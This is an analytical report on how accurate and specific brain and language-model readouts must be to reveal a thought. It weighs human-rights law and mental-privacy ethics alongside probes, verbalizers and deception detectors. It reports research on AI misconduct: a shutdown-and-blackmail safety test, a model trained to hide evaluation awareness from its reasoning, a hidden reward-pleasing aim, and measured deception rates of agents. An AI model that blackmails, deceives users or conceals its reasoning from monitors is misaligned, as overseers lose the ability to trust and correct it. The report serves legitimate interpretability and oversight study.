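# How accurate and how specific a readout must be to reveal a thought

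## What it means to read a thought from a brain or a language model

A readout is any statement about an inner state that is based on measurements of a brain or of a language model's internals. Neuroscientists have drawn readouts from brain scans since the early 2000s, and AI researchers now draw them from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Some readouts identify what a person was looking at, while others are little better than guesses. Human rights law gives people a right not to reveal their thoughts, which raises the question of how good a readout must be before it reveals one. The answer also matters for language models, because their developers use readouts to look for things a model does not put into words.

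In a simulated safety test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into sentences. One of the sentences was "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me," a suspicion the model had not expressed.

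Even if the model did suspect a test, the report could still be a guess. The scenario is contrived, and a person who read only the transcript might well have written the same sentence. The tool is itself a language model that began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could have inferred this itself. The report is a disclosure only if it is true and depends on the state the tool measured, meaning that the tool would have produced something different if the model had believed Kyle was a real engineer.

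Neither condition is easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can observe what the model believed. They found that the tool tended to report awareness of a test less often after they made the test prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks the model's suspicion. But they do not claim that the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To get labels for checking such tools, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put a marker in its final response whenever it recognizes an evaluation, while keeping that recognition out of its written reasoning. They then score other tools against the marker.

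### The right not to reveal one's thoughts

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers divide this freedom into an outer and an inner part. States may restrict outward conduct, such as worship or teaching, where the law provides for it and public safety or the rights of others require it. The inner part, the forum internum, covers thought and belief themselves. Shaheed (2021), reporting to the UN General Assembly as Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, said in *Freedom of thought* that states may never interfere with this inner part. The relevant rule for readouts comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the Covenant. Its *General comment No. 22* (1993) states that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts"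 and bases this rule on the Covenant's ban on coercion in matters of belief and its separate right to privacy.

The European version is narrower. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), authorities may not require people to reveal their religious beliefs or to act in ways that would let others infer them. The guide places this rule under the freedom to manifest a religion, which can be restricted, whereas the right to hold a belief is absolute. *Freedom of Religion or Belief in the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) argues from the case law that the Court weighs competing factors even in cases about the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought and belief. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) doubt that every unexpressed mental state can be protected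 absolutely, since courts routinely require witnesses to disclose what they know about a crime.

None of these texts sets a standard of accuracy, a gap that ethicists writing on brain reading have tried to fill. The European cases concern oaths, identity cards and school reports, where the information comes from the person or from an official record. A machine readout may be wrong, and a wrong readout reveals no thought, though it can still do harm. Shaheed treats freedom from punishment for one's thoughts as a separate part of the right, and observes that a state may violate this freedom whether or not it identified the thoughts correctly. Accuracy therefore matters to the right not to reveal one's thoughts, but not in the same way to the right not to be punished for them.

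### What the tools take in and give out

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The model uses the final list to predict which token is likely to come next. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, likens activations to neural activity because neither can be understood just by looking at it. But a brain scanner captures only a blurred sample of what billions of neurons are doing, while a researcher with access to a language model can record every number exactly, so the difficulty with models is almost entirely in interpreting the numbers.

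A linear probe scores an activation for one property that the researcher chose beforehand. The researcher gathers activations from examples with and without the property and fits a weight to each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum (w · h + b, where h is the activation, w the weights and b a constant) is high for one group and low for the other. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, is fitted to ordinary user conversations and items from published tests, so its score can measure only the difference between those two groups.

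Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's strength. To interpret a feature, a person or another model inspects the passages where it is most active and writes a short description, called the feature label. For example, when Opus 4.6 worked on a sum whose answer was 491, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found active features labeled "ends with 91". A label is a hypothesis about the feature and may describe it poorly.

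A verbalizer receives an activation where a language model would normally receive a word, and writes sentences in response. Some verbalizers, called activation oracles, answer a researcher's question. The tool used in the blackmail test writes a description without being asked a question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no descriptions known to be correct for training the verbalizer, so they trained a second network to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They rewarded the verbalizer for keeping the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals; returning the average activation every time would score zero. This is indirect evidence that the descriptions carry information about the activations, but it does not test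 each sentence in them. The verbalizer was also first trained to imitate summaries in which another model guessed, from the text alone, what a language model would be attending to. Its descriptions can therefore include confabulations, which are fluent claims that are false or have no basis in the activation. Anthropic gives the example of a description that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text.

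A deception detector uses the activations that a model computes while writing an answer, or in some versions the answer itself, to produce a score for whether the model is lying or misleading. Many are linear probes trained on honest and dishonest answers. The user chooses a cut-off, and the detector flags answers that score above it as deceptive. A lower cut-off catches more lies but raises the false positive rate, which is the share of honest answers that the detector flags.

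### Accuracy and content specificity

Each of these tools should be judged on two separate measures, accuracy and content specificity. Accuracy is how often the readout is correct, and it means little unless compared with the score that guessing would reach. Content specificity is how finely the readout distinguishes one possible content from the others.

A less accurate readout can reveal more of a thought if it is more specific. Suppose one scanner can tell whether a volunteer is thinking of a person or a building, and is right in 95 trials out of 100, where guessing would be right in 50. Suppose another scanner names which of 100 acquaintances the volunteer has in mind, and is right in 30 trials out of 100, where guessing would be right in one. The second scanner is wrong most of the time, but its accuracy is 30 times chance, compared with about twice chance for the first. When it is right,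 it also reveals whom the volunteer has in mind, which the volunteer might want to keep private and the first scanner can't detect.

Brain reading has become more specific. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) reviews early studies in which researchers could tell from neural activity what type of object a person was viewing, from a fixed list such as face, house or cat. Researchers later predicted which new image a person was viewing and reconstructed rough pictures of it, though accurate predictions still required tightly controlled experiments.

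A single description from a verbalizer can be right about the general theme and wrong about the specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on a text about Korean historical records and had another model check each claim in the description against the text. Claims about the theme, such as that the text concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, were correct more often than claims that it named a particular historical figure. Many of the false claims were close to the truth, such as a reference to a specific chronicle of the dynasty that the text never mentioned. A reader could therefore trust the description more when it said that the text mentioned a Korean historical figure than when it said which one. The check covered only claims about the text, which can be verified. Applying the same pattern to claims about what the model was thinking is an extrapolation, though a reasonable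 one.

In the blackmail test, the sentence about "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" contains a coarse claim, that the model suspected a test, and a finer one, that it thought the purpose of the test was to manipulate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evidence concerns only the coarse claim, because their grading scheme sorts descriptions by whether they show awareness of an evaluation. Their grader agreed with human graders on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. This figure measures agreement about what the descriptions mean, not the accuracy of the readout, and would be just as high if every description were a confabulation.

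A coarse reading can still matter in law, at least for religion, where revealing a yes-or-no fact can be enough for a violation. In *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), a man who wanted to practise law had to reveal that he was not an Orthodox Christian in order to avoid a religious oath. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation even though this disclosed nothing about what he did believe. It found another in *Grzelak v. Poland* (2010), where a dash on a pupil's school reports showed only that he had taken neither religion nor ethics.

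### Passing thoughts, lasting traits and stored information

Some readouts, however accurate, reveal lasting traits rather than thoughts. One brain study that McCarthy-Jones cites predicted people's political stance from the structure of their brains. Brain structure stays much the same whatever a person is thinking about, so a readout from it can't reveal a passing thought. A decoder that identifies the object someone is looking at, by contrast, detects a state that may be gone a second later.

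People may care more about keeping the trait private, and the law makes a related distinction. Ligthart and colleagues explain that a "belief" under Article 9 must reach a certain level of seriousness, cohesion and importance, so a fleeting idea about which socks to wear does not qualify. But under the interpretation in *General comment No. 22*, freedom of thought covers thought on all matters.

For language models, the corresponding difference is between the weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and the activations, which change with every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to pursue the hidden aim of pleasing the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. That aim, if the model has it, persists across conversations, but a description of one activation that mentions the reward model is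 evidence about only one moment. A claim about the trait requires many such descriptions, taken from varied prompts.

A state can contain information that is not part of any thought the system has. When a person is in a crowd, the light on their retina carries the pattern of every face in view, and a good enough decoder could recover a face the person never noticed. That readout would be accurate and highly specific, but the decoder would not have read a thought.

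Language models raise the same problem. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* separated test items from user conversations in all six models examined, though the models almost never wrote that they were being evaluated and the probe's scores were barely related to such statements. The models may have suspected a test without saying so, or the probe may have detected only the kind of text they were processing. The test items included school mathematics problems, and a model's activations will reflect that it has processed such a problem whether or not it infers anything about who is asking and why. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence that the model uses this information as a sign of a test.

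Readouts in plain English have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their main difficulty in grading was separating descriptions that refer to a test setting from those that only describe a task's format. On GPQA, a set of science questions, they counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". The distinction is defensible, but even the GPQA description might reflect only that the model recognized the style of the question.

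There is no agreed definition of "thought". Shaheed notes that international law leaves the word undefined and that scientists and philosophers disagree about it. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, for example, reserves it for mental products with rich content and excludes emotions and preferences, while others reject that boundary. Anthropic writes of "Claude's thoughts" without arguing that Claude has them, and whether a language model has any is disputed. This report asks which readouts would reveal a system's thoughts if it has them.

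## Legal and ethical arguments about how good a reading must be

Most ethicists and legal scholars who write on brain reading argue that how good a reading must be depends on how it will be used. The field has not agreed on a figure, such as 90 per cent, above which a reading would count as a disclosure. But whether a reading is good enough to use is a different question from whether it reveals a thought, and either can be true without the other.

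### Accuracy, reliability and informativity

Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, propose five criteria for judging whether a method could threaten mental privacy in practice. Accuracy is the percentage of times the method correctly identifies the state it targets. Reliability is how well its results hold over time and across people. Informativity is how relevant the results are to the purpose at hand. Concealability is the extent to which someone could use the method without the subject noticing, and enforceability is the extent to which someone could use it against the subject's will.

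A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of error a method makes. Mecacci and Haselager point out that a court might tolerate a method that misses some guilty people, but would be less willing to rely on one with false positives, which could convict an innocent person. Reliability needs separate testing because brains differ between people and change over time. A decoder that works on one group of volunteers may fail on other people, or on the same people a year later. A linear probe can similarly fail on prompts unlike the ones researchers fitted it to.

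To illustrate informativity, Mecacci and Haselager discuss research by Huth and colleagues on how the brain represents the meaning of language. The research indicated that different areas of the cortex encode 12 broad domains of meaning, including "person", "visual" and "time", with varying accuracy. A decoder based on this work might give some idea of whether someone was thinking of a person or a car, but it is unclear whether it could establish which person or car. The brain may well represent those details in different patterns of activity that the method can't tell apart.

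Better accuracy would not remove this limit. If the 12 domains were equally likely, guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time, and a decoder that was always right would still narrow the possibilities only by a factor of 12. If someone were thinking about a particular friend, it would reveal that they were thinking about a person, but the friend's identity would stay private until someone built a finer decoder.

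Informativity resembles content specificity, but it depends on the question someone is asking. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, describe a test that uses scalp electrodes to look for the P300, a brain wave that indicates that a suspect recognizes an object. The test gives only a yes or no, but if the object is a knife that only the attacker or a witness could have seen, that answer may be more useful to a detective than a long account of the suspect's other thoughts.

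High accuracy can also conceal how little of a reading comes from the brain. Mecacci and Haselager examine a study in which Ponseti and colleagues tried to identify people with pedophilia by scanning participants' brains while they looked at pictures of people of different ages and genders. The researchers classified 95 per cent of participants correctly, with no false positives. But the scans only distinguished a general state of arousal from a baseline. The researchers inferred sexual preference from the pictures they had chosen to show, and the same arousal in response to other pictures would have supported a different conclusion.

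Mecacci and Haselager think this method could help therapists monitor patients, but that a criminal court might still find it inadequate. In *United States v. Powers*, an American appeals court rejected evidence from an older device that measures sexual arousal in the body and has comparable average accuracy. The participants with pedophilia in the brain study had also admitted their preference and cooperated fully, and the method would probably perform worse on people trying to hide it.

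That difficulty affects accuracy figures in general. To score a decoder, researchers need to know which state each person was in, and for many mental states they can find out only by asking. The figures therefore come from people willing to disclose their thoughts, although the right not to reveal them matters most to people who want to keep them private. The problem is harder with language models because researchers cannot assume that a model's account of its own state is honest or well informed.

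People still have some protection because it is hard to read a brain secretly or against the person's will. A person in a scanner can ruin the data by moving or by thinking about something else, and Mecacci and Haselager report that even a shift of attention alters how the brain represents what it is processing. Covert use is easier with the cheap headsets that companies sell for gaming, which could collect brain data for purposes the user never agreed to. A language model has neither protection, since researchers can record its activations without its cooperation, so whether a reading exposes anything depends only on the quality of the reading.

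### The chain of inference from brain data to a mental state

Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, describes the steps from a brain measurement to a conclusion about a mental state. A functional MRI scanner detects changes in the oxygen content of blood. Researchers infer from these changes that more blood has flowed to a region, then that neurons there were more active, and then that the person was in a certain mental state. Often they want to know more, such as whether the person took part in a crime or is likely to commit one. Any of these steps can fail. For example, blood flow sometimes increases for reasons other than neural activity. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data*, the second article in the same series, warns that errors can compound when researchers apply several inferential models in sequence.

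Inferring a mental state from neural activity is a particular problem because the supporting experiments run in the opposite direction. Researchers typically put volunteers into a state such as anxiety and record the pattern of brain activity, which shows how likely the pattern is when someone is anxious. A person reading a brain needs to know how likely someone is to be anxious when the pattern appears, and the first probability does not determine the second. If the pattern also accompanies other states, finding it does not establish anxiety. Neuroscientists call this the problem of reverse inference. Chandler compares it to interpreting a smile, since people smile when they are amused but also in stressful and unpleasant situations.

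Chandler writes about people, but readings of language models also involve reverse inference. An example is concluding that a model suspects a test because it scores high on the probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Whether the model uses the information the probe detects is a further question.

On one view, reverse inference is a matter of probability, and researchers can gradually improve it by collecting richer data on more mental states. Researchers can also ask an easier question. Chandler notes that machine learning has done well at telling apart variants of one phenomenon, such as which of several kinds of object a person is seeing, and less well at picking out one state from a large and mixed set. But a decoder limited to the outputs "anxious" and "calm" will give one of them even when the person is angry.

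Laboratory results may also not carry over to ordinary life. Researchers who study deception usually have to ask volunteers to lie, and Chandler asks whether these volunteers have the same motive to deceive as people in a real interrogation. Likewise, a pattern that accompanies the false memory of a word on a list may be of little use for identifying a mistaken eyewitness. A similar doubt applies to deception detectors trained on lies that a language model was instructed to tell.

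Many studies establish a pattern across a group of participants, but a particular person may not fit it, especially if the group left out people of their age or background. Researchers avoid this problem when they train a decoder on the same person they will use it on. They usually avoid it with a linear probe too, because they fit the probe to the activations of the model they want to read. They still have to show that the probe works in situations unlike those in its training data.

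### A threshold relative to existing methods

Chandler doubts that these weaknesses should lead courts and employers to demand very high reliability. People already judge other minds, often badly, so a brain-based method should be assessed by whether it is better than the method it would replace or supplement. In court, the usual method is to watch how witnesses behave and consider whether their story is plausible. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's model instructions, judges warn juries against jumping to conclusions from a witness's demeanor. Jurors are also more likely to believe some people than others for irrelevant reasons, such as physical attractiveness.

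Chandler's main example is "brain mapping" in India, a technique that uses electrodes to look for signs that a suspect recognizes details of a crime. Indian courts have dealt with it since at least 2002, although forensic scientists there have criticized it vigorously. Several American courts have rejected a similar technique. Brain mapping appeals to people in India partly because the alternatives include police violence and long jail stays before trial. In *Rajan v. State of Kerala*, a man accused of sexual assault offered to undergo any scientific test to prove his innocence. The court found that a negligent investigation had let the real culprit escape and needlessly kept the accused in custody for three years.

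A comparative standard prevents courts from holding a new method to a level of reliability that their present methods never reach. Chandler does not argue that this justifies brain mapping. A technique has to be useful, and even one that improves on present methods may be too expensive or may leave decisions to experts whom lawyers cannot effectively question.

The standard can help decide whether to rely on a reading, but it can't establish whether the reading reveals a thought, because it depends on how accurate the alternative is. If the existing method is little better than chance, a decoder could outperform it and still be only slightly better than chance. A method can also outperform the alternative without revealing any thought. Ligthart and colleagues cite a study of forensic psychiatric patients in which adding brain scans to conventional risk assessment raised the accuracy of predicting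 reoffending from 64 to 82 per cent. That may be a real improvement, but predicting someone's behavior years later does not reveal what they were thinking in the scanner.

Disclosure does depend on a different comparison, between what the scanner shows and what an observer could conclude from the person's face and words. If the conclusions are the same, the thought may be exposed, but not by the scanner. For a language model, the corresponding comparison is with an input-only baseline, the score someone could reach from the text without looking inside the model. A readout such as the one in the blackmail test has to beat that baseline before it can be credited with a disclosure.

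### Decoded states, inferred traits and attempted speech

In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) distinguishes decoding a current mental state from inferring a trait or risk through statistical correlations. An employer or insurer can learn something intimate, such as a person's raised risk of depression, from a recording of the brain's electrical activity without decoding any thought.

Ienca argues that decoding a current mental state and making a statistical inference about a person do different kinds of harm. Decoding is objectionable largely because it gives access to the state, whatever anyone does with the result. Statistical inference does harm by adding to a profile that others can use to sort, price or exclude people. Ienca would therefore regulate decoding through informed consent tied to a specific purpose, and statistical inference through a review of purpose, necessity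 and proportionality. This suggests that the harm of decoding depends more on accuracy, since a decoder that gets the current thought wrong has not gained access to it, while a person can be excluded because of a wrong entry in a profile as easily as a correct one.

Existing decoders infer thoughts rather than extract them directly. Every method Ienca surveys, from reconstructing an image a person sees to describing a scene they have never put into words, relies on a model that has learned how brain activity relates to mental content. The model then infers the most probable content from new activity. Some decoders of continuous language also use a large language model to predict which words are likely. One might object that such a system generates a thought and then attributes it to the person.

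Ienca replies with the example of a private diary. A reader must know the language, supply the context and fill in what the writer left unsaid. Reading the diary without permission is still a violation, because the wrong is gaining access to content the writer meant to keep private. A brain reading can therefore violate privacy even though it is an interpretation.

The comparison with a diary is a good answer to anyone who thinks that interpretation makes a reading harmless. It is less useful when a decoder's interpretation is wrong or comes mostly from the decoder itself. The words in a diary limit what an honest reader can make of them, but a fluent language model can produce a plausible sentence from very little information, and that sentence may owe more to the model's training than to the brain. The comparison therefore holds only if the output depends on the brain activity. Researchers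 can test the same condition more easily in verbalizers, because they can alter a language model's activations directly.

Accuracy can be highest where the threat to privacy is low. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) discuss implants that restore speech to people with paralysis. A patient in one trial averaged 78 words per minute, and later systems have reached near-perfect accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Sankaran and Chiong argue that the ethical assessment should depend on whether the user meant to communicate the language the device decodes.

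According to Ienca, some devices read signals in the motor cortex that accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, while others read signals about meaning from a wider network that is active whether or not the person wants to communicate. A decoder of meaning poses a greater threat than a near-perfect decoder of attempted speech, even if it is much less accurate, because it could pick up something the user had decided to keep private. The speech decoder mostly discloses what its user is trying to say.

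Intent does not remove every concern about speech implants. Ienca notes that the same motor signals could reveal the progress of a neurodegenerative disease even if no one decodes a sentence. *Promises but Also Perils*, a reply in the same journal issue, accepts that the distinction is valuable but warns that a decoding capacity developed for a good purpose may be put to other uses.

The distinction has a rough counterpart in language models, although they have no motor cortex. Much of the information in an activation serves to predict the next token. A readout that recovers this token may be highly accurate and still disclose only what the model was about to write. To reveal something the model was not going to write, a readout has to recover other information from the activation.

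### Why an absolute right makes the threshold matter

European human rights law treats a brain reading very differently if it reveals a thought. Ligthart and colleagues explain that the right to freedom of thought in Article 9 of the European Convention applies only if the reading reveals "thoughts" or "beliefs". Otherwise, the reading falls under the right to private life in Article 8, which a state may limit if the measure has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly accepted compulsory DNA sampling on these grounds, even though cell samples contain sensitive information about a person's health and relatives.

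Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so the state may not use a reading above the threshold, however serious the crime. A reading below the threshold does not interfere with that right, and the state can weigh the intrusion against the needs of a murder investigation. A small error about how much a reading reveals can therefore decide the case, whereas it would only shift the balance a little if the right permitted balancing.

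This gives lawyers a reason to define "thought" narrowly. Ligthart and colleagues (2022) report the legal scholar Malcolm Evans's warning that a broad definition could turn ordinary advertising into a violation, since the right also forbids certain ways of changing people's minds. McCarthy-Jones would instead extend protection to diaries and internet searches, arguing that they can be part of thinking itself. Shaheed observes that absolute protection for such material would cause complications, including in the justice system, and that the right to privacy already covers it.

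Even a perfect reading might fall below the threshold if it reveals the process of thinking but not the content. Ligthart and colleagues point out that a brain scan may show that a person is remembering, calculating or deceiving without showing what they are remembering or lying about. They leave open whether the absolute right covers such a reading. Similarly, a high score from a deception detector for a language model may show that the model is lying, but it doesn't show what the model takes to be true.

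Some scholars want to separate absolute from ordinary protection by the seriousness of the intrusion. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Mental Privacy*, model their version on the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which applies only above a minimum level of severity. They suggest four factors:

- how much control the method leaves to the person;
- how important it is to the person to keep that kind of mental state private;
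- the context in which the reading takes place;
- how vulnerable the person is.

Hacking a brain implant, for example, would leave its user no control over the disclosure, while most current scans need at least some engagement from the subject. A political opinion has a stronger claim to protection than a memory of a holiday sunset. The authors leave out the purpose of the reading because considering it would reintroduce balancing.

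Accuracy is not one of the four factors, and it would fit badly among them. If a less accurate decoder made an intrusion less serious, a government could escape the absolute ban by using worse equipment. It makes more sense to consider accuracy first, when asking whether the reading revealed a mental state at all, and to ask about seriousness only if it did. That first question is still awkward for an absolute right, because accuracy comes in degrees and the legal answer must be yes or no.

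McCarthy-Jones raises the possibility of abandoning the absolute rule. Judges already issue warrants to search homes, and they might also issue warrants for a "mental search" that used brain scans or an analysis of all the data a person has left behind. Judges could then weigh a decoder's accuracy, and a poor decoder would be harder to justify because it would contribute little to the investigation. The drawback is that a sufficiently good decoder, used for a sufficiently important reason, would become lawful.

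The threshold can also change after a recording is made, because later methods might extract more from it. Ligthart and colleagues contrast the electrode test of whether someone recognizes a knife, which looks for one brain wave, with a functional MRI scan of the whole brain for the same purpose. The scan may contain much more information than its users can now interpret, so a scan that reveals no thoughts today could reveal some in ten years. The same is true of stored activations from a language model.

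### Whether a false reading can violate the right

Chandler writes that brain data may threaten mental privacy either because they actually support inferences about the mind or because people make decisions about someone in the belief that they do. In the second case, a worthless device could threaten mental privacy if a judge or employer trusted it. Elsewhere in the article, Chandler takes the narrower view that brain data can threaten mental privacy only if they allow an inference to a mental state.

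The argument for the narrower view is that a false reading reveals no thought. Suppose a scanner indicates that a suspect recognized a knife the suspect had never seen. The suspect's real thoughts are as private as before. The UN Human Rights Committee's rule covers a person's own thoughts, and the suspect never had the thought the scanner reported, so the reading did not violate the right not to reveal one's thoughts.

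Those who accept this can still say that the suspect was wronged, because falsely attributing a thought to someone and acting on it is a separate wrong. In a passage that Ligthart and colleagues quote, Shaheed applies the separate freedom from punishment to thoughts that are only "inferred". People can also be harmed without being punished. Chandler asks whether it is fair to set aside a person's own account of their memory in favor of brain data, and warns that people who defer to a machine may come to doubt their own perceptions. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data* adds that such evidence could help some people prove what they say but make others even less likely to be believed.

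Most false readings are most clearly classified as misattribution, a separate wrong, but some still disclose part of a thought. If a person is thinking about a car and a decoder identifies the wrong one, it still reveals that the person was thinking about a car.

A false reading can also force someone to reveal what they really think. Chandler observes that people sometimes ask for a reading of their minds to dispel an assumption others have made about them. Someone a scanner has wrongly marked as hostile to the government may have to explain their actual views to clear their name. The false reading reveals nothing by itself, but it pressures the person to reveal the truth, much as the religious oath did in the *Alexandridis* case.

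The ordinary right to privacy is easier to violate. Ligthart and colleagues report that, according to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, merely generating and collecting data about a person affects this right, because the person loses some control over the information. The European Court defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable individual and does not require that it be true. A compulsory scan could therefore interfere with privacy even if the decoder failed completely, although the scan could not then be said to have exposed a thought.

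The reasons for protecting mental privacy support the same conclusion. For McCarthy-Jones, the strongest reason is that people who fear exposure will censor their own thinking. One study found that after the 2013 revelations about mass internet surveillance, searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 10 per cent. That surveillance recorded searches, not brain activity, but self-censorship depends on what people believe about being watched, so a scanner that did not work could have the same effect on people who thought it did. This is a good reason to forbid such a scanner, but it doesn't show that the scanner would reveal anything.

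The philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubts that a right to mental privacy has clear content. Ryberg asks, in a question that McCarthy-Jones quotes, what distinguishes technological from natural ways of approaching other people's mental lives. People constantly infer one another's thoughts from faces and behavior, sometimes very accurately, and nobody thinks a perceptive friend violates a human right by doing so. Supporters of the right therefore have to explain what a violation requires beyond correctly inferring a thought.

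McCarthy-Jones offers several answers. One is that technology can overpower the defenses people have evolved for hiding their thoughts, which gives whoever controls it an unfair advantage. Another is that people may be coerced, because they feel they have no real choice about handing over their data. These answers have different consequences for false readings. A decoder that performs no better than a perceptive friend does not overpower anyone's defenses, so the first answer would protect people only from readings that work. Coercion is wrong whether or not the reading succeeds, because the wrong lies in forcing a person to submit.

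## What an accuracy score implies about a single reading

A false reading reveals no thought, so whether a particular reading exposed something depends on how likely it is to be correct. A tool's published scores do not give this probability, because they summarize many test cases in a mix that the researchers chose. A tool that is right about nearly everything it flags in one setting can be wrong about most of what it flags in another.

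### The chance that a flag is right

A deception detector's hit rate is the share of deceptive replies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest replies it flags. Neither rate is the probability that a flagged reply is deceptive, which is the probability needed for a reverse inference from flag to deception.

Bayes' rule gives that probability, but it needs the base rate as well as the two rates. If h is the hit rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of all replies that are deceptive, then

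P(deceptive | flagged) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The fraction is the share of all replies that are both deceptive and flagged, divided by the share that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, roughly what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 for an early deception probe. In 100,000 replies, it would produce these flags:

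| Share of replies that are deceptive | Deceptive replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

Odds make the calculation quicker. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate, here 95. Multiplying the odds that a reply is deceptive by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. If 1 per cent of replies are deceptive, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 95 to 99, slightly worse than even. According to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (Kallner, 2017), doctors commonly want a likelihood ratio of at least 3 before they use a test to support a diagnosis. By that standard 95 is very strong evidence, but in this example it doesn't fully offset the rarity of deceptive replies.

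American security agencies have long faced this problem with the polygraph. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a test that catches half of all liars. If half of the people tested are lying, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, someone who fails has an 81 per cent chance of being a liar. If an agency uses the same test to screen staff of whom one in 1,000 is lying, the chance is 0.4 per cent. The Council found that the base rate, meaning the share of people tested who are lying, affects the balance of true and false alarms far more than the test's accuracy or the cut-off does.

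A test can have high overall accuracy even when most of the people who fail it are innocent. In another of the National Research Council's examples, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the agency sets a strict cut-off. Only 41 people fail, two of them spies, yet the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly. The agency would classify 99.9 per cent correctly if it cleared everyone without testing.

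For language models, the base rate depends on the model and the task. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday computer tasks, such as returning an online purchase, under pressures such as an instruction from someone who appeared to have authority. Another model checked each agent's report to the user against the log of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs it could decide, it judged 24.84 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's to be deceptive, 1.73 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. At these base rates, a flag from the detector in the table would be right about 97 per cent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus 5, every flag would be false. The tasks were meant to tempt the models, so deception is probably rarer in ordinary use, which would make flags less trustworthy.

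A second reading can help a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first. With a base rate of 0.1 per cent, one flag with a likelihood ratio of 95 would put the chance of deception at 9 per cent, and a second, independent flag with the same ratio would raise it to 90 per cent. Running the same probe on the same reply again would add nothing, because any error would recur. The National Research Council notes that doctors often follow a screening test with a more accurate one, and that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. For an AI agent, the log of its actions can sometimes serve as the follow-up.

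### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers on deception detectors emphasize a single score called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off is lowered and both rates rise from 0 to 100 per cent. Kallner equivalently defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

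AUROC does not include the base rate, so it cannot give the chance that a flag is right. It also doesn't determine the hit rate at a particular false positive rate because, as Kallner points out, any number of different curves enclose the same area. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90 per cent of lies above every honest reply but cannot tell the other 10 per cent from honest replies. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it catches about 90 per cent of lies. The second scores 90 per cent of honest replies below every lie but cannot tell the other 10 per cent from lies, so a cut-off that keeps false positives to 1 per cent catches only 10 per cent of lies. If 1 per cent of replies are deceptive, a flag from the first detector is right about 48 per cent of the time, and a flag from the second is right about 9 per cent of the time.

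A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs at a low false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues tested a linear probe for false claims on runs by Gemini models and obtained an AUROC of 0.979. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, the probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs, or 18.9 per cent. At 2 per cent it caught 56.8 per cent, and at 5 per cent it caught all of them. They replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations, so whatever the probe detected was available from the text.

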